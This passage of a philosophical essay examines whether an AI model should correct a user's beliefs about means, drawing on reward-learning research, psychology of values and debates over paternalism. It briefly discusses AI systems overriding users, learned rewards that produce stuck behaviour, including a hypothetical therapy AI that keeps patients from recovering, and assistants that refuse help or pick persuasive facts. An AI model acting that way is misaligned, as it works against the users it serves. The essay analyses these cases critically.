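It seems reasonable, then, to take users at their word about their ends, as a working assumption that they can correct. But "Health matters most to me" is equally true of Nina and Omar, and it doesn't show whether the fast is worth anything in itself, which decides whether they should carry on after the correction. The assistant can use the statement to identify which belief to check, and the user's response to the correction to help find out whether anything else is at stake.

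For the response to be informative, the correction has to change only the user's beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can alter what a person does, for instance through manipulative advertising. The person's new behaviour could then mean either that they are sensibly pursuing new ends or that the machine has overridden their old ones. If Omar gives up the fast after one clear explanation, we can reasonably conclude that he cared about it less than he seemed to, but we can't conclude much if he gives it up after twenty increasingly insistent messages.

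Armstrong and Mindermann propose calling an action an override if it puts a person in a situation where their behaviour serves their own reward function badly. By that definition, a machine also overrides people when it fails to make them perfectly rational, so avoiding overrides would mean interfering more. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot which best served human preferences "would take control away from an irrational human", and they say that their model doesn't yet capture self-determination. An assistant could therefore know exactly what Nina wants and still have no right to decide for her, because the calculation leaves out her own right to decide, as Groll describes it.

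### Recovering ends from people with false beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show that a program can sometimes learn what people want even when their beliefs are false. Instead of watching people act, the program shows them two short sequences of events and asks which they prefer. Marklund and Van Roy assume that people give each sequence a score, which they call the bootstrapped return:

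score = *r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + *r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + … + *r*(*s*_{T−1}, *a*_{T−1}) + *V*(*s*_T)

Each *r* is the reward of one step, made up of a state *s* and an action *a*. The last term, *V*(*s*_T), is how good the person thinks it is to end up in the final state, given what they expect to happen next. People usually choose the sequence with the higher score, but they sometimes choose the other by mistake, especially when the scores are close.

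Suppose someone wants a robot on a grid to reach some treasure in as few steps as possible. In sequence A, the robot takes one step to the left-hand edge. In sequence B, it takes two steps toward the treasure. A is better if we count only the steps taken. Most people would choose B, because it leaves the robot closer to the treasure. But a person who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, would choose A.

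A program that uses the real grid, and assumes that the person knows it too, would have trouble explaining this choice. One existing method, which scores each action by how far it falls short of the best available, would infer that the person finds moving left from that edge rewarding, and so would treat a means as an end. A program that uses the bootstrapped return can attribute the choice to a high *V* at the edge, which reflects the false belief, and still place the reward at the treasure.

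The program can separate the two because *r* counts at every step and *V* counts only at the end. If two sequences finish in the same state, *V* cancels out and the person's choice depends on *r* alone. For the juice fast, we could ask users to compare ten days on juice with ten days of ordinary meals, supposing both leave them in the same condition. Omar would choose the juice, while Nina, who values it only for her health, would have no reason to prefer it.

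Marklund and Van Roy tested this in a simulation on a grid of 25 squares. Two simulated people wanted a robot to go to the top right corner and stay there. One of them wrongly believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so valued every corner highly. The program learned from their comparisons of sequences three squares long. It recovered the same reward function from both people, although they made different choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the average error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned much more slowly when people's choices depended more on what they expected to happen later, and faster when the sequences ended in the same place.

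These "people" were programs that chose according to the formula, so the simulation shows that the method works if people choose this way, but not that they do. It is also impractical, because users won't make 15,000 comparisons to help an assistant understand their diet.

Marklund and Van Roy also prove that the method recovers people's goals, given enough choices, under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function can express the person's preferences over whole futures. The second is that the person has a consistent picture of how the future unfolds, even if it is false, and prefers one short sequence to another exactly when they prefer the future they expect to follow it. The long run in this picture must not depend on where one starts. That condition fits a robot moving around a grid better than Groll's patient with gangrene, for whom losing a toe is permanent. The method also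 requires that people see enough of each sequence to judge whether they are getting what they want.

The result doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. They said we would need an assumption about how people turn ends and beliefs into choices, and the formula is one. If that assumption is wrong, the method can fail. For example, none of the three methods that Marklund and Van Roy compare is sure to recover the goals of people who have false beliefs and judge each step by how far it falls short of the best available step.

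A robot that has learned the reward can plan with an accurate map and ignore the person's false belief. An assistant can't do this for the juice-faster, because the juice-faster does the fasting and will keep acting on the belief until somebody corrects it.

### What happens when a means counts as an end

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Common methods of learning from people's choices don't distinguish these cases, because they score each sequence of states only by the rewards within it and leave out *V*, the further reward the person expects after the sequence ends. When people do think ahead, their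 expectations end up in the learned reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is *V* plus a constant, so every means looks like an end.

Marklund and colleagues show that this can be disastrous, even though a program rewarded for the steps towards a goal should tend to take them. Their example has three states. In the ordinary state, which has a reward of 0, the program can stay or try to move on, and each attempt succeeds with a small probability *ε*. If it succeeds, it reaches a stepping stone with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal, which has a large reward *M*. After the goal, it returns to the ordinary state.

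Let *M* be 20 and *ε* be 0.01. The best policy is always to move on. Its average reward per step is *ε*(*M* − 1)/(1 + 2*ε*), or about 0.19, because the program spends 98% of its time in the ordinary state. Suppose the program has the rewards slightly wrong and thinks the stepping stone is worth 1, a twentieth of what the goal is worth. It then expects an average of about 0.21 from always moving on and 1 from staying on the stepping stone, so it stays there forever. It would have averaged 0 by never leaving the ordinary state, but its true average reward is now −1, the worst any policy can achieve.

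The error matters because the goal is hard to reach again and the stepping stone is easy to stay on. If the stepping stone is worth a twentieth as much as the goal, the program gets stuck whenever *ε* is below 1/19. If *ε* were 0.1, its estimate for moving on would be about 1.75, and the error would do no harm. But Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of confusion between reward and value, however small, the program does as badly as possible if the goal is rare enough and rewarding enough.

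Something similar has happened in practice. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, a program learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward function based on human feedback. To finish the level, the player has to climb a ladder and get a key, but the program climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment often involves resisting a compulsion, such as handwashing, for a minute at first and then for longer. A system that had learned to value the early steps might keep patients practising for a minute at a time, since a cured patient would stop coming. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their formal definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real cases like these, which would leave the therapist outside their proof, although the reasoning is persuasive.

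Health also improves slowly, and a juice fast is easy to repeat. An assistant that recorded "enjoys juice fasts" after talking to Nina might suggest another every month, which would serve an end she never had.

The opposite mistake, treating an end as a mere means, can also do harm. In the invented numbers, if an assistant assumes that Nina wants the fast for itself and says nothing, she fasts and loses 0.5. If it assumes that Omar wants only health and talks him out of fasting, he loses 1.5. An assistant that doesn't know which of them it is talking to can avoid both losses by giving the evidence and leaving the choice to the user. If they believe the evidence, Nina will stop fasting and Omar will carry on.

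## How often do people's stated values divide cleanly?

It would help to know whether most users are more like Nina or Omar. If most are like Nina, an assistant that gets the facts right will usually settle the choice too. If most are like Omar, it will often correct people without changing their choices, because those choices depend on something else.

No study seems to have counted how often people's stated values divide cleanly into an end and a belief about means, so any percentage would be a guess. A count would need a large set of real conversations in which people give a value as the reason for a choice, and a way to tell which of those values divide this way.

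Some recent language-model tools do part of this job. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), a paper on how much AI systems contribute to shared work, has a model list the outcomes of a dialogue, identify the "high-level goals or purposes" behind them, and assign each outcome to exactly one goal. The division is always clean because the instructions require it. The parent's decision to take the faraway job, both for the money and as an act of devotion, would have to go under one goal or the other. *Generative Goal Modeling* (2025) extracts goals from interview transcripts and arranges them as software engineers do, with lower-level goals contributing to higher-level ones. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) is closer to what we need because its model must record beliefs, goals and commitments separately. But it studies two people working together on a search mission, which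 supplies their goal, so neither has to say what matters in life. Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025) collects values that users state outright to its assistant Claude, but only as labels, without the choices they were meant to support.

A better tool would still have only the text, so someone would have to go back and ask people, or correct the belief and see how they respond. Psychologists, market researchers and decision analysts have used similar methods for decades, though always to answer a slightly different question.

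### Two lists of values

In 1973 the psychologist Milton Rokeach published a survey of 36 values in two lists. Terminal values were desirable end-states, such as world peace or salvation, and instrumental values were desirable ways of behaving, such as being honest or logical. If people think of these as two kinds of value, their ratings should reflect the distinction.

Early studies suggested that people's stated values divide cleanly into ends and means. Shalom Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky collected ratings of Rokeach's values from 455 people in Israel and 331 in Germany, then made a statistical map that placed values close together when people rated them alike. *Toward a universal psychological structure of human values* reported that ends and means fell into separate regions of the map. *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* (1990) reported the same split in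 every sample, including Hong Kong.

In 1992 Schwartz withdrew the finding that people's terminal and instrumental values form separate groups. People had read one list and then the other, and he concluded that they had probably used the rating scale a little differently on each, which alone would make values from the same list look related. His own survey presents 30 values as nouns and 26 as adjectives. Before rating each list, people pick out and rate their most and least important values, which keeps their use of the scale steady. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) reports that the distinction between terminal and instrumental values disappeared in results from 25,863 people in 97 samples across 44 countries, with most samples made up of schoolteachers or university students.

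He also describes a check by Weishut (1989), who asked 166 Israeli teachers to rate 89 values, 16 of which appeared as both a noun and an adjective, such as "ambition" and "ambitious". The two forms got almost the same ratings and were related to the teachers' backgrounds and attitudes in almost the same way.

Rokeach's instrumental values are ways of behaving, and a person can want to be honest for no further reason. Schwartz himself says that someone who ranks being helpful as important is treating helpfulness as an end worth promoting, and Rokeach accepted that any terminal value can serve another one. The result doesn't show that people fail to distinguish what they want for itself from what they want for its effects, because nobody asked them about that or about any particular choice. It does mean that an assistant can't keep a list on which health and freedom are ends and ambition and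 thrift are means, because whether a value is an end for a given user doesn't depend on what the value is called.

### Asking why, over and over

Market researchers have a method that seems well suited to separating ends from means. In a laddering interview, the interviewer starts with something concrete that a person likes about a product and keeps asking "Why is that important to you?" until the person runs out of answers. In a 1984 study, one airline passenger's ladder went from the type of aircraft to more space, then to physical comfort, getting more done, a sense of accomplishment and finally self-esteem. Researchers combine many ladders into a chart with product features at the bottom and personal values at the top.

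The interviewer only asks upwards, from means to ends. A passenger who thinks that self-esteem also helps them get more done cannot say so, and the neat chain may therefore come from the questions. Van Rekom and Wierenga (2002), in *Means-End Relations*, found contrary answers in the data anyway. In a 1995 study of why people want to lose weight, almost as many answers ran from self-esteem to physical appearance as the other way. The same study contained a loop from self-esteem to confidence to achievement and back to self-esteem. In a study of recycling, people wanted to avoid landfills to save the environment, and to save the environment to avoid landfills.

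Researchers interviewed 20 Dutch students about what they wanted from an employer and selected the eleven goals that came up most often as ends, including "feel fine", "personal development" and "get far in your career". They then mailed a questionnaire to a thousand students. For each of the 55 pairs of goals, it asked whether the first led to the second and, elsewhere on the form, whether the second led to the first. Of the 146 students who replied, 136 answered all of these questions.

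When a student had said that one goal led to another, the odds that they also said the reverse were on average about 3.3 times higher than when they hadn't. If goals formed a hierarchy, those odds should have been lower. The figure varied a lot between students. Among the 126 for whom van Rekom and Wierenga could estimate it, 70 (56%) leaned towards two-way links, 45 (36%) towards one-way links, and the rest neither way.

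Some people tick yes to everything, which would produce two-way links that mean little. To check for this, Van Rekom and Wierenga simulated 10,000 sets of answers for each student, keeping the total for every goal the same but shuffling the links. Real students still gave more two-way answers than the simulated ones, although only ten students stood out individually. The test excluded fifteen others who had said yes so often that there was nothing to shuffle. In a second study, 146 employees of a Dutch software firm answered questions about what motivated them at work. They showed a stronger tendency toward two-way answers, with odds between about five and ten times higher.

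The 36% is probably the nearest thing to a rate in any of this research, but it is a share of people rather than statements, and it measures which way they lean rather than whether their goals divide cleanly. The questionnaire asked what leads to what, and causes can run both ways. Confidence helps people achieve things, and achieving things makes them more confident, so a student who says that each leads to the other may be right. Such a student may want both for their own sake and each for the sake of the other, which De Font-Reaulx's formula allows. The answers undermine the idea that asking "why?" often enough brings you to the one real end.

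Van Rekom and Wierenga also had students rate how important each goal was. The ratings were practically unrelated to a goal's height in the chart from the interviews (a correlation of −0.09) but rose with its number of links to other goals (0.74). "Get far in your career" came near the top of the chart, but students didn't think it especially important. With only eleven goals, these correlations are rough. Still, an assistant that keeps asking a user why something matters, then treats the last answer as what they most care about, is probably making the same mistake as someone who assumes the goals at the top of the chart matter most.

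It remains unclear how often ladders branch, or how often the same person would give the same ladder twice.

 

Phillips and Reynolds reviewed the assumptions behind laddering and say that both forms of the method still need validating. "Hard" laddering makes people climb one ladder at a time, while "soft" laddering lets them talk more freely. Van Rekom and Wierenga (2007), in *On the hierarchical nature of means-end relationships in laddering data*, advise researchers to test for a hierarchy before drawing conclusions from one.

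### Ends that people forget to mention

A statement can also fail to divide because half of it is missing. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in a decision. The students then ticked the relevant objectives on a longer list of about 30 and marked which of those they had already written down.

| Decision | People | Objectives they had named | Objectives they recognised only on the list |
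|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a business school (full-time students) | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing a business school (weekend executive students) | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

People left out more than half of what they later called relevant. The internship group was making the decision at the time and had a week to think about it, with a reminder halfway through.

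People also left out objectives that mattered to them. In the two business-school studies, 71% and 79% of people had failed to name at least one of their top five objectives, and 10% and 35% had failed to name the most important one. The internship group rated the objectives they had forgotten 6.8 out of 9 on average, against 7.4 for those they had remembered.

Bond and colleagues included a decoy in the internship ratings, "allows me to mentor other employees". It scored only 2.9, so people weren't approving everything put in front of them. But someone who ticks "is challenging" may be making up their mind on the spot, in Moran's sense, in which case the list helped create the objective it seems to have revealed. Bond and colleagues also note that they have no direct evidence that forgetting objectives leads people to make worse decisions.

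The researchers with perhaps the best data on people's stated goals considered sorting those goals into means and ends, but chose not to. They explain that one person may want to increase their knowledge only to get a pay rise, while another enjoys knowing things, so the same answer can be a means for the first and an end for the second. An assistant faces the same difficulty when it tries to sort a user's goals.

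Their results matter most when a user gives one reason for a large decision. Suppose someone writes, "I want to earn more, so I'm taking the job at the bank." If the assistant shows that another offer pays better, it has answered the reason they gave. But going by these studies, the user probably has several other reasons they would recognise at once if someone mentioned them, and the bank may still be the better choice on those. Follow-up work suggests that people can think of more of these reasons themselves. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, found that people named more objectives, of no lower quality, when they saw the names of broad categories, or when someone challenged them to do better and warned them that important objectives were missing.

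### "Never, at any price"

Some people state a value as an absolute, saying, for example, that no benefit could justify cutting down an old-growth forest. Psychologists call this a protected value. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) reports seven small experiments that tested how firmly people hold such values.

In the first study, an interviewer asked 50 students in Philadelphia about 13 acts, such as electing a politician who had made racist comments or using baby rabbits to test cosmetics. The students called 57% of the acts unacceptable however great the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to think of a benefit that would make each of these acts acceptable. They thought of one about half the time, but changed their answer in only 23% of those cases. In a later online experiment, people who had found such a counterexample changed their answer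 40% of the time, and in another they did so about half the time. In the remaining cases, people kept their answer despite their own counterexample, much as many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left their contradictions unresolved.

People also held less firmly to absolute values when the risk of violating them was small. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine they were officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might, for example, drive a wild plant to extinction. Some said they could accept the wheat only if it did no harm. These people still approved it 43% of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, but less than 8% of the time when the chance of harm was one in ten.

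Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". That seems right about the claim that a value must never be traded off, but people can give up that claim and still care about the value as an end. In one experiment, most of the counterexamples traded some of a thing for more of the same thing, such as some species for a larger number of species. A person who would sacrifice one forest to save ten still cares about forests for their own sake, and has only admitted that the number of forests matters. So when a user writes "health matters most to me", an assistant has good reason not to hold them to "most", but no reason to doubt that they care about health.

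People who won't change their minds are more interesting for this question. Baron and Leshner draw on earlier studies in which people with protected values for forests said they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if buying the shares would change nothing. These people are following a rule about their own actions. Showing that their refusal has no effect on any forest wouldn't count against it, since they have already accepted that.

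All of this evidence comes from students and paid internet volunteers, who mostly answered questions about public policy. Baron and Leshner say it does not show how people behave. Someone may be more or less absolute about their own diet than about a policy on wheat.

### When the value comes before the fact

So far we have assumed that people's beliefs about means are independent of their values, but they may not be. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, asked people how wrong various acts were regardless of their consequences, and what consequences they expected. The acts came from invented dilemmas, such as killing one person to save several in the trolley problem, and from real issues such as capital punishment. The more wrong people thought an act was in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected from it.

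A moral view of a policy doesn't logically settle whether the policy works. Someone could believe that executions are wrong and that they deter murder. But Ditto told Murdock, a writer for the University of California's newsroom, that people who think the death penalty is wrong also tend to think it doesn't work. In *What Is Right Is Right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto describe one part of the process as "factualization", in which people construct factual-looking justifications for a moral view they already hold.

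The correlation alone doesn't show that people's values shape their factual beliefs, because people may come to condemn an act after years of believing that it does harm. But a person who reasons as Ringel and colleagues describe would write the same sentence as one who started from the evidence: "I'm against the death penalty because it doesn't deter anyone." The first person's belief about deterrence rests on their opposition to the death penalty, so refuting the belief would not remove the basis for that opposition.

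During the 2016 American presidential campaign, Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter, Jason Reifler and Thomas Wood showed people journalists' corrections of claims Donald Trump had made in his convention speech and in a debate. They report in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020) that the corrections made people's beliefs more accurate, even among his supporters, but did not measurably change people's opinion of him.

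The experiments show that voters, like Omar, can accept a correction and keep their choice. This doesn't prove that the choice didn't rest on the facts. The corrected claims were the candidate's, and nobody had asked his supporters whether those claims were among their reasons. A voter may have twenty reasons to back a candidate and can lose one without being inconsistent, and one exaggerated claim in a speech reveals little about a politician. The experiments also measure belief and choice separately, as a proper count of users' statements would have to do.

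### Which statements divide

None of these researchers set out to study sentences like the juice-faster's, so the following sorting is partly inference.

Plans tend to divide cleanly into an end and a belief about means when the person expects to see a result. Someone who says "I need to sleep better, so I have a drink before bed" expects the drink to improve their sleep, and would notice, or could be shown, that it doesn't. These cases are the easiest for an assistant but the least studied, because research has mostly dealt with careers, life goals and public policy.

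When a user gives a single reason for a big decision, their stated values usually divide only partly into ends and means. An assistant can check that reason, but participants in Bond and colleagues' studies left out about half of what mattered to them, and there is little reason to think users typing a quick message do better.

When broad personal goals support each other, neither is consistently the means or the end. Someone might say "I work hard because achieving things gives me confidence" today and the reverse tomorrow, and mean both equally. Evidence about whether hard work builds confidence is relevant to them, but it won't show which of the two is their end.

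Rules about one's own conduct hardly divide into ends and means. Someone who says "I care about forests, so I won't own shares in that company" is stating such a rule, though it sounds like a plan for saving forests. An assistant that responds by explaining how little one shareholder matters has misunderstood it. The religious fast is another example.

Moral and political positions that come with a factual reason are harder to divide than they look. "The death penalty is wrong because it doesn't deter anyone" seems to divide more cleanly than anything else on this list, into a value and a claim that researchers can test. If the claim is false, an assistant can say so. But a user who accepts the correction and still opposes executions hasn't contradicted themselves. Their opposition depended less on deterrence than the word "because" suggested.

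## Is disputing a belief about means itself an intrusion?

Even when a user's belief about means is false, it may not be an assistant's place to dispute it. The usual starting point for this question is Mill's unsafe bridge, where a passer-by may seize someone trying to cross only if the fall is certain and there is no time to warn them. Mill reasons that liberty consists in doing what one desires, so pulling back someone who would certainly fall takes away nothing they wanted. Someone who faces only a risk may want to cross badly enough to accept it, so in that case Mill allows only a warning.

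An assistant almost always deals with risks rather than certain harm. Ten days on juice may do a particular user no lasting harm, and the assistant can usually warn them before they start. Mill saw nothing intrusive in such a warning. He says elsewhere in *On Liberty* that concern for someone's good justifies reasoning with them or even entreating them, but not compelling them.

### From warnings to bans

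The distinction between ends and means doesn't explain why Mill stops at a warning, since Sarah Conly uses the same distinction to defend bans. She would ban cigarettes because most smokers want a long and healthy life, and smoking defeats that end. Warnings haven't stopped them, so in her view a government that bans cigarettes helps smokers get what they already want. A smoker who has weighed the risk and still prefers to smoke could object that the ban overrides their ends too. But Conly argues only about means and still concludes in favor of coercion.

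In the Storrs Lectures, Sunstein prefers soft measures because people differ and governments make mistakes. Neither reason comes from the distinction between ends and means. An assistant can use the distinction to decide which belief to question, but it still has to choose how to do so.

| Method | With the juice-faster | What the distinction supports |
|---|---|---|
| **Informing** | Says what ten days on juice does to the body | Supports it, because the fact bears on whether the fast serves health |
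| **Arguing** | Explains why the fast won't help and answers objections | Supports it as long as the argument is about the fast's effects |
| **Asking** | Asks what they expect the fast to do for them | Supports it, though a series of leading questions is really an argument |
| **Framing** | Opens with the muscle they may lose, or calls the fast "extreme" | Doesn't settle it, because framing affects how they weigh things as well as what they believe |
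| **Withholding help** | Refuses to write a shopping list, for their own good | Would allow it, as it would allow a ban, so any objection has to come from the user's right to decide |

Withholding help may not be the mildest of these, even though the assistant does nothing. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, discusses a case from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin in which a woman refuses to help a friend with a carpentry project because she thinks he relies too much on other people. Shiffrin sees no paternalism if she tells him so and he comes to agree, but if she just refuses, she has put her judgment about his good in place of his. An assistant that declines to write the shopping list without giving a reason does the same, and the user can't respond because they don't know what the objection is.

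### Can giving reasons be paternalistic?

Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, argues that paternalists wrong the people they want to help by replacing those people's judgment with their own, which they believe is better. Giving someone reasons usually avoids this wrong, because it leaves the judgment to them and gives them a chance to show that they can exercise it.

He divides the will into three powers. Recognition is the ability to see something as worth wanting, discrimination is the ability to choose among the things one sees as worth wanting, and satisfaction is the ability to carry out the choice. In his main example, a recovered alcoholic wants her adult son never to drink. She could try to keep him ignorant of alcohol's appeal, for instance by eating with him only in restaurants that don't serve it, which would interfere with recognition. She could exaggerate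 the dangers, which would distort his power of discrimination. Or, if he had already decided not to drink, she could hide that a hard-drinking friend had called to invite him out, which would interfere only with satisfaction.

All three involve deceiving him for his own good, but Cholbi thinks the first is the most objectionable and the last the least. Anyone who had decided not to drink would face much the same question of how to avoid it, so a mother who interferes at that point takes over little that is distinctively her son's. She also shows more trust in him, since she accepts his decision and doubts only that he will keep to it. This is why Cholbi considers strong paternalism generally worse than weak paternalism. He is comparing interferences that concern the same end, and accepts that someone might mind interference with how they attend the church of their choice more than interference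 with which pasta they buy.

The juice-faster's case shows that a claim about means can affect more than the power of satisfaction. Suppose an assistant exaggerates the dangers of the fast to make the user give it up. Even if it says nothing about whether health should come first, it interferes with the user's power of discrimination, as the mother does with her son's when she exaggerates. If the user also values the fast as a spiritual practice, as Omar did, they give that up to avoid a danger that isn't there. An assistant therefore has to be accurate about means to respect the user's ends.

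Cholbi's ranking also covers only the paternalistic part of a wrong. Tying someone to a chair to keep them from eating a dessert interferes with satisfaction, while lying to them about how it tastes interferes with discrimination. He thinks the lie is more paternalistic, but tying them up may still be worse overall.

In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), the philosopher George Tsai argues that giving someone good reasons can insult them and intrude on their thinking. His main example is Claire, who has offers from law schools and from doctoral programmes in philosophy. Her father, Peter, thinks she can't weigh everything she ought to consider. He presents her with income statistics, placement data and testimonials about the climate for women in each profession. He makes clear that he wants her to choose law, and he isn't open to changing his own mind.

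As Galley sets out the argument, Peter acts paternalistically because he distrusts Claire's ability to gather and weigh the evidence herself, conveys that distrust to her, and intrudes on her deliberation before she has had a chance to work through the question, when she still has another month to decide. Even if everything Peter tells her is true, the decision will be less her own than it would have been.

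Cholbi accepts much of this. He agrees that someone who floods another person with reasons while hurrying them towards a choice can fail to respect their judgment, so he claims only that offering reasons typically deflects the charge. Galley replies that each of the three conditions comes in degrees. Everyone lacks time and information, and nobody would try to persuade someone they fully trusted to have got the matter right. On this view, Peter is at fault for distrusting Claire so much, showing it so forcefully, and refusing to listen to her. If he had mentioned one article she might have missed and asked what she made of it, few people would object.

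### Asked and not asked

Suppose one user asks, "Is a ten-day juice fast good for my health?" Another writes, "Health matters most to me, so I'm doing a ten-day juice fast. Can you write me a shopping list?" The assistant could give both users the same facts, but Tsai's conditions apply differently to the two cases.

The first user has raised the doubt themselves, so the assistant can answer without any opinion about how well they reason. With the second, it has to suppose that they may not know something. That is a mild kind of distrust, and it differs from Peter's, since a person can lack a fact and be perfectly able to use it. (Tsai's condition concerns motives, and it isn't obvious that an assistant has any. Cholbi's account is easier to apply here because he looks at the mistrust an act shows, whatever the actor feels.)

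Whether the assistant conveys distrust depends largely on wording. Galley suggests that hedges and prefaces help because they acknowledge that the decision belongs to the other person. "You may already know this, but most of the weight people lose on these fasts is water" treats the second user as someone who can take a fact and use it. But a preface can also disguise distrust. A dietitian who asks for the shopping list and gets the same gentle warning for the fifth time will probably not feel respected.

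Tsai's third condition is the hardest for an assistant to avoid, since an assistant can produce Peter's whole dossier in a few seconds. A user who asks for a shopping list and gets nine paragraphs on metabolism has to read through the assistant's thinking before doing any of their own. One or two sentences, followed by the list, would give them the relevant fact without taking over their thinking. Even a user who asked about health has not asked whether the fast is worth doing, or whether they should care about something else more.

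*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, agrees with him that rational persuasion can be disrespectful, but argues that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. This makes what the person asked for much more important. If Claire had asked her father for everything he knew, he might still have distrusted her and shown it, but he would not have been acting against her will. A user who writes, "I know the risks, I just want the list," has told the assistant not to argue, so on this view even a short, tactful lecture would go against their will.

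Most users don't say whether they want to hear what the assistant thinks. The will account gives little guidance in these cases, because someone who hasn't thought about a possible correction has no settled will about it. It seems reasonable to presume that people want to hear, at least once, a fact that bears on the goal they have just named, and to drop the presumption as soon as they say otherwise. Bondy (2024), who also replies to Tsai, argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is paternalistic about how a person goes about finding things out. If so, an unrequested fact about juice might intrude on how the user investigates the question, but not on their decision about whether to fast.

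### The insult of saying nothing

An assistant can't avoid the problem by keeping quiet. Galley imagines David, a professor on his way to lecture academics about vaccine misinformation, who talks to a waitress named Rebecca. She is five months pregnant and plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she thinks the government has falsified the science. David has the evidence for his lecture with him but doesn't mention it, because he has decided that she can't weigh it.

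Galley argues that David treats Rebecca paternalistically by not arguing with her, and that he should attribute her view to an error in her reasoning, such as relying on bad sources, rather than to an inability to reason about the subject. The argument concerns moral and political beliefs, including the factual claims that support them, so it doesn't cover every mistake about diet. But Cholbi counts withholding information from people for their own good as paternalism. An assistant that stays silent because it expects the juice-faster to be too committed or too fragile to hear the evidence has made a judgment about them that they can't see or contest.

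There can be better reasons to stay silent. David might have said nothing because he wanted to drink his coffee, and Galley would not object to that. An assistant might reasonably say nothing because the error is trivial or the user has already heard the point.

### When to stop

Fleisje's *Paternalistic persuasion* (2023) offers a way to tell when giving reasons has become pressure. It draws on about 200 video-recorded consultations at a Norwegian hospital, in ten of which the patient was reluctant to do what the doctor suggested.

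A woman with bowel cancer had to choose between two equally effective drug treatments. She rejected one because an earlier doctor had told her it could cause disabling numbness. Her new doctor explained how to avoid severe numbness and why the alternative might be riskier for her, and the patient said she now felt the treatment she had rejected was best. In another consultation, a man facing a kidney stone operation dreaded the needle for a spinal block and wanted a general anaesthetic. The doctor asked about his fears and offered him sedatives, but kept returning to the spinal block. When he asked again about the general anaesthetic, she told him it involved enough medication to stop his breathing. He finally, hesitantly, agreed to the spinal block.

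Fleisje says the first doctor convinced the woman and the second persuaded the man, though Cholbi and Tsai use "persuasion" for both. The woman changed her preference, while the man apparently gave up on his. Fleisje considers only the second case paternalistic, because the doctor dismissed what the man wanted and he may have undergone a treatment he didn't want. She thinks doctors may sometimes do this but should notice when they do.

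The woman didn't fully understand what a treatment would do, and information corrected that. The man was reluctant mainly because of the needle, which information about safety didn't address. If the juice-faster has understood the evidence and still wants to fast, repeating it wears down their patience. An assistant may also mistake "fine, I won't" for agreement, since it can't hear the kind of hesitation that Fleisje's recordings captured.

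Some beliefs about means are harder to question even once. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, considers beliefs that people hold largely for personal reasons, such as belonging to a group, and on which their reputation for good judgment depends. Someone who tries to change such a belief has three options, and Marshall finds something disrespectful in each. Sticking to the evidence is insensitive to the person's reasons for holding the belief. Telling them that they believe it to fit in is uncivil. Appealing to their need to belong without saying so is manipulative.

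Marshall says he favours persuasion, and claims only that these are moral costs, which other considerations may outweigh. His argument applies best to claims such as that the death penalty doesn't deter murder, but it may also apply to a juice fast, which can be part of belonging to a community. Of the three options, sticking to the evidence seems the least bad for an assistant, which knows too little about a stranger's motives to raise them and shouldn't exploit them. Marshall also thinks fully informed consent would plausibly remove the disrespect, which is another reason to treat a direct question differently from a passing remark.

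### Choosing the facts

An assistant that gives only accurate information still decides which information to give. Sunstein's fuel-economy label shows that a true statement can make people care more about whatever it singles out. The philosopher Thomas Mitchell argues that online advertisers and political campaigns risk misleading their audiences when they choose who sees which arguments, even if every argument is sound. An assistant chooses arguments for one particular person in every conversation. It could tell an anxious user about fainting and a vain user about muscle loss, and both would probably stop fasting without knowing that it had picked the fact most likely to persuade them.

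In *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann (2024) paired people so that one could either let the other choose between a lottery and a safe sum or impose one of them. When the choosers knew the odds, the rate of imposition fell by more than 60%. So people seem to share the intuition behind deferring on ends, that an informed choice deserves more respect than an uninformed one.

But many were less careful to make sure the choice was informed. In one of the experiments, the person in charge could decide what to tell the chooser, and about 80% passed on the information. Those who imposed an option were 29.7 percentage points less likely to pass it on. People were also 13.4 points less likely to inform the chooser if they thought the chooser's mistake would lead to the option they themselves preferred. An assistant that corrects the juice-faster's false belief should therefore be equally ready to correct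 a false belief that stops someone from eating a harmless food, even if the assistant would rather they ate something else.

### What guides people who restrict others

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism*, studied what people do when nobody is misinformed. They had 303 people in a Cologne laboratory set menus for strangers. Each menu could contain up to three options, and options that paid more immediately paid less overall. One menu offered a choice of €15 in six months, €3 now and €10 in six months, or €5 now and €1 in six months. The menu-setters could remove any options as long as they left one. They earned nothing by removing options, and they could instead mark an option as inadvisable or write the stranger a message.

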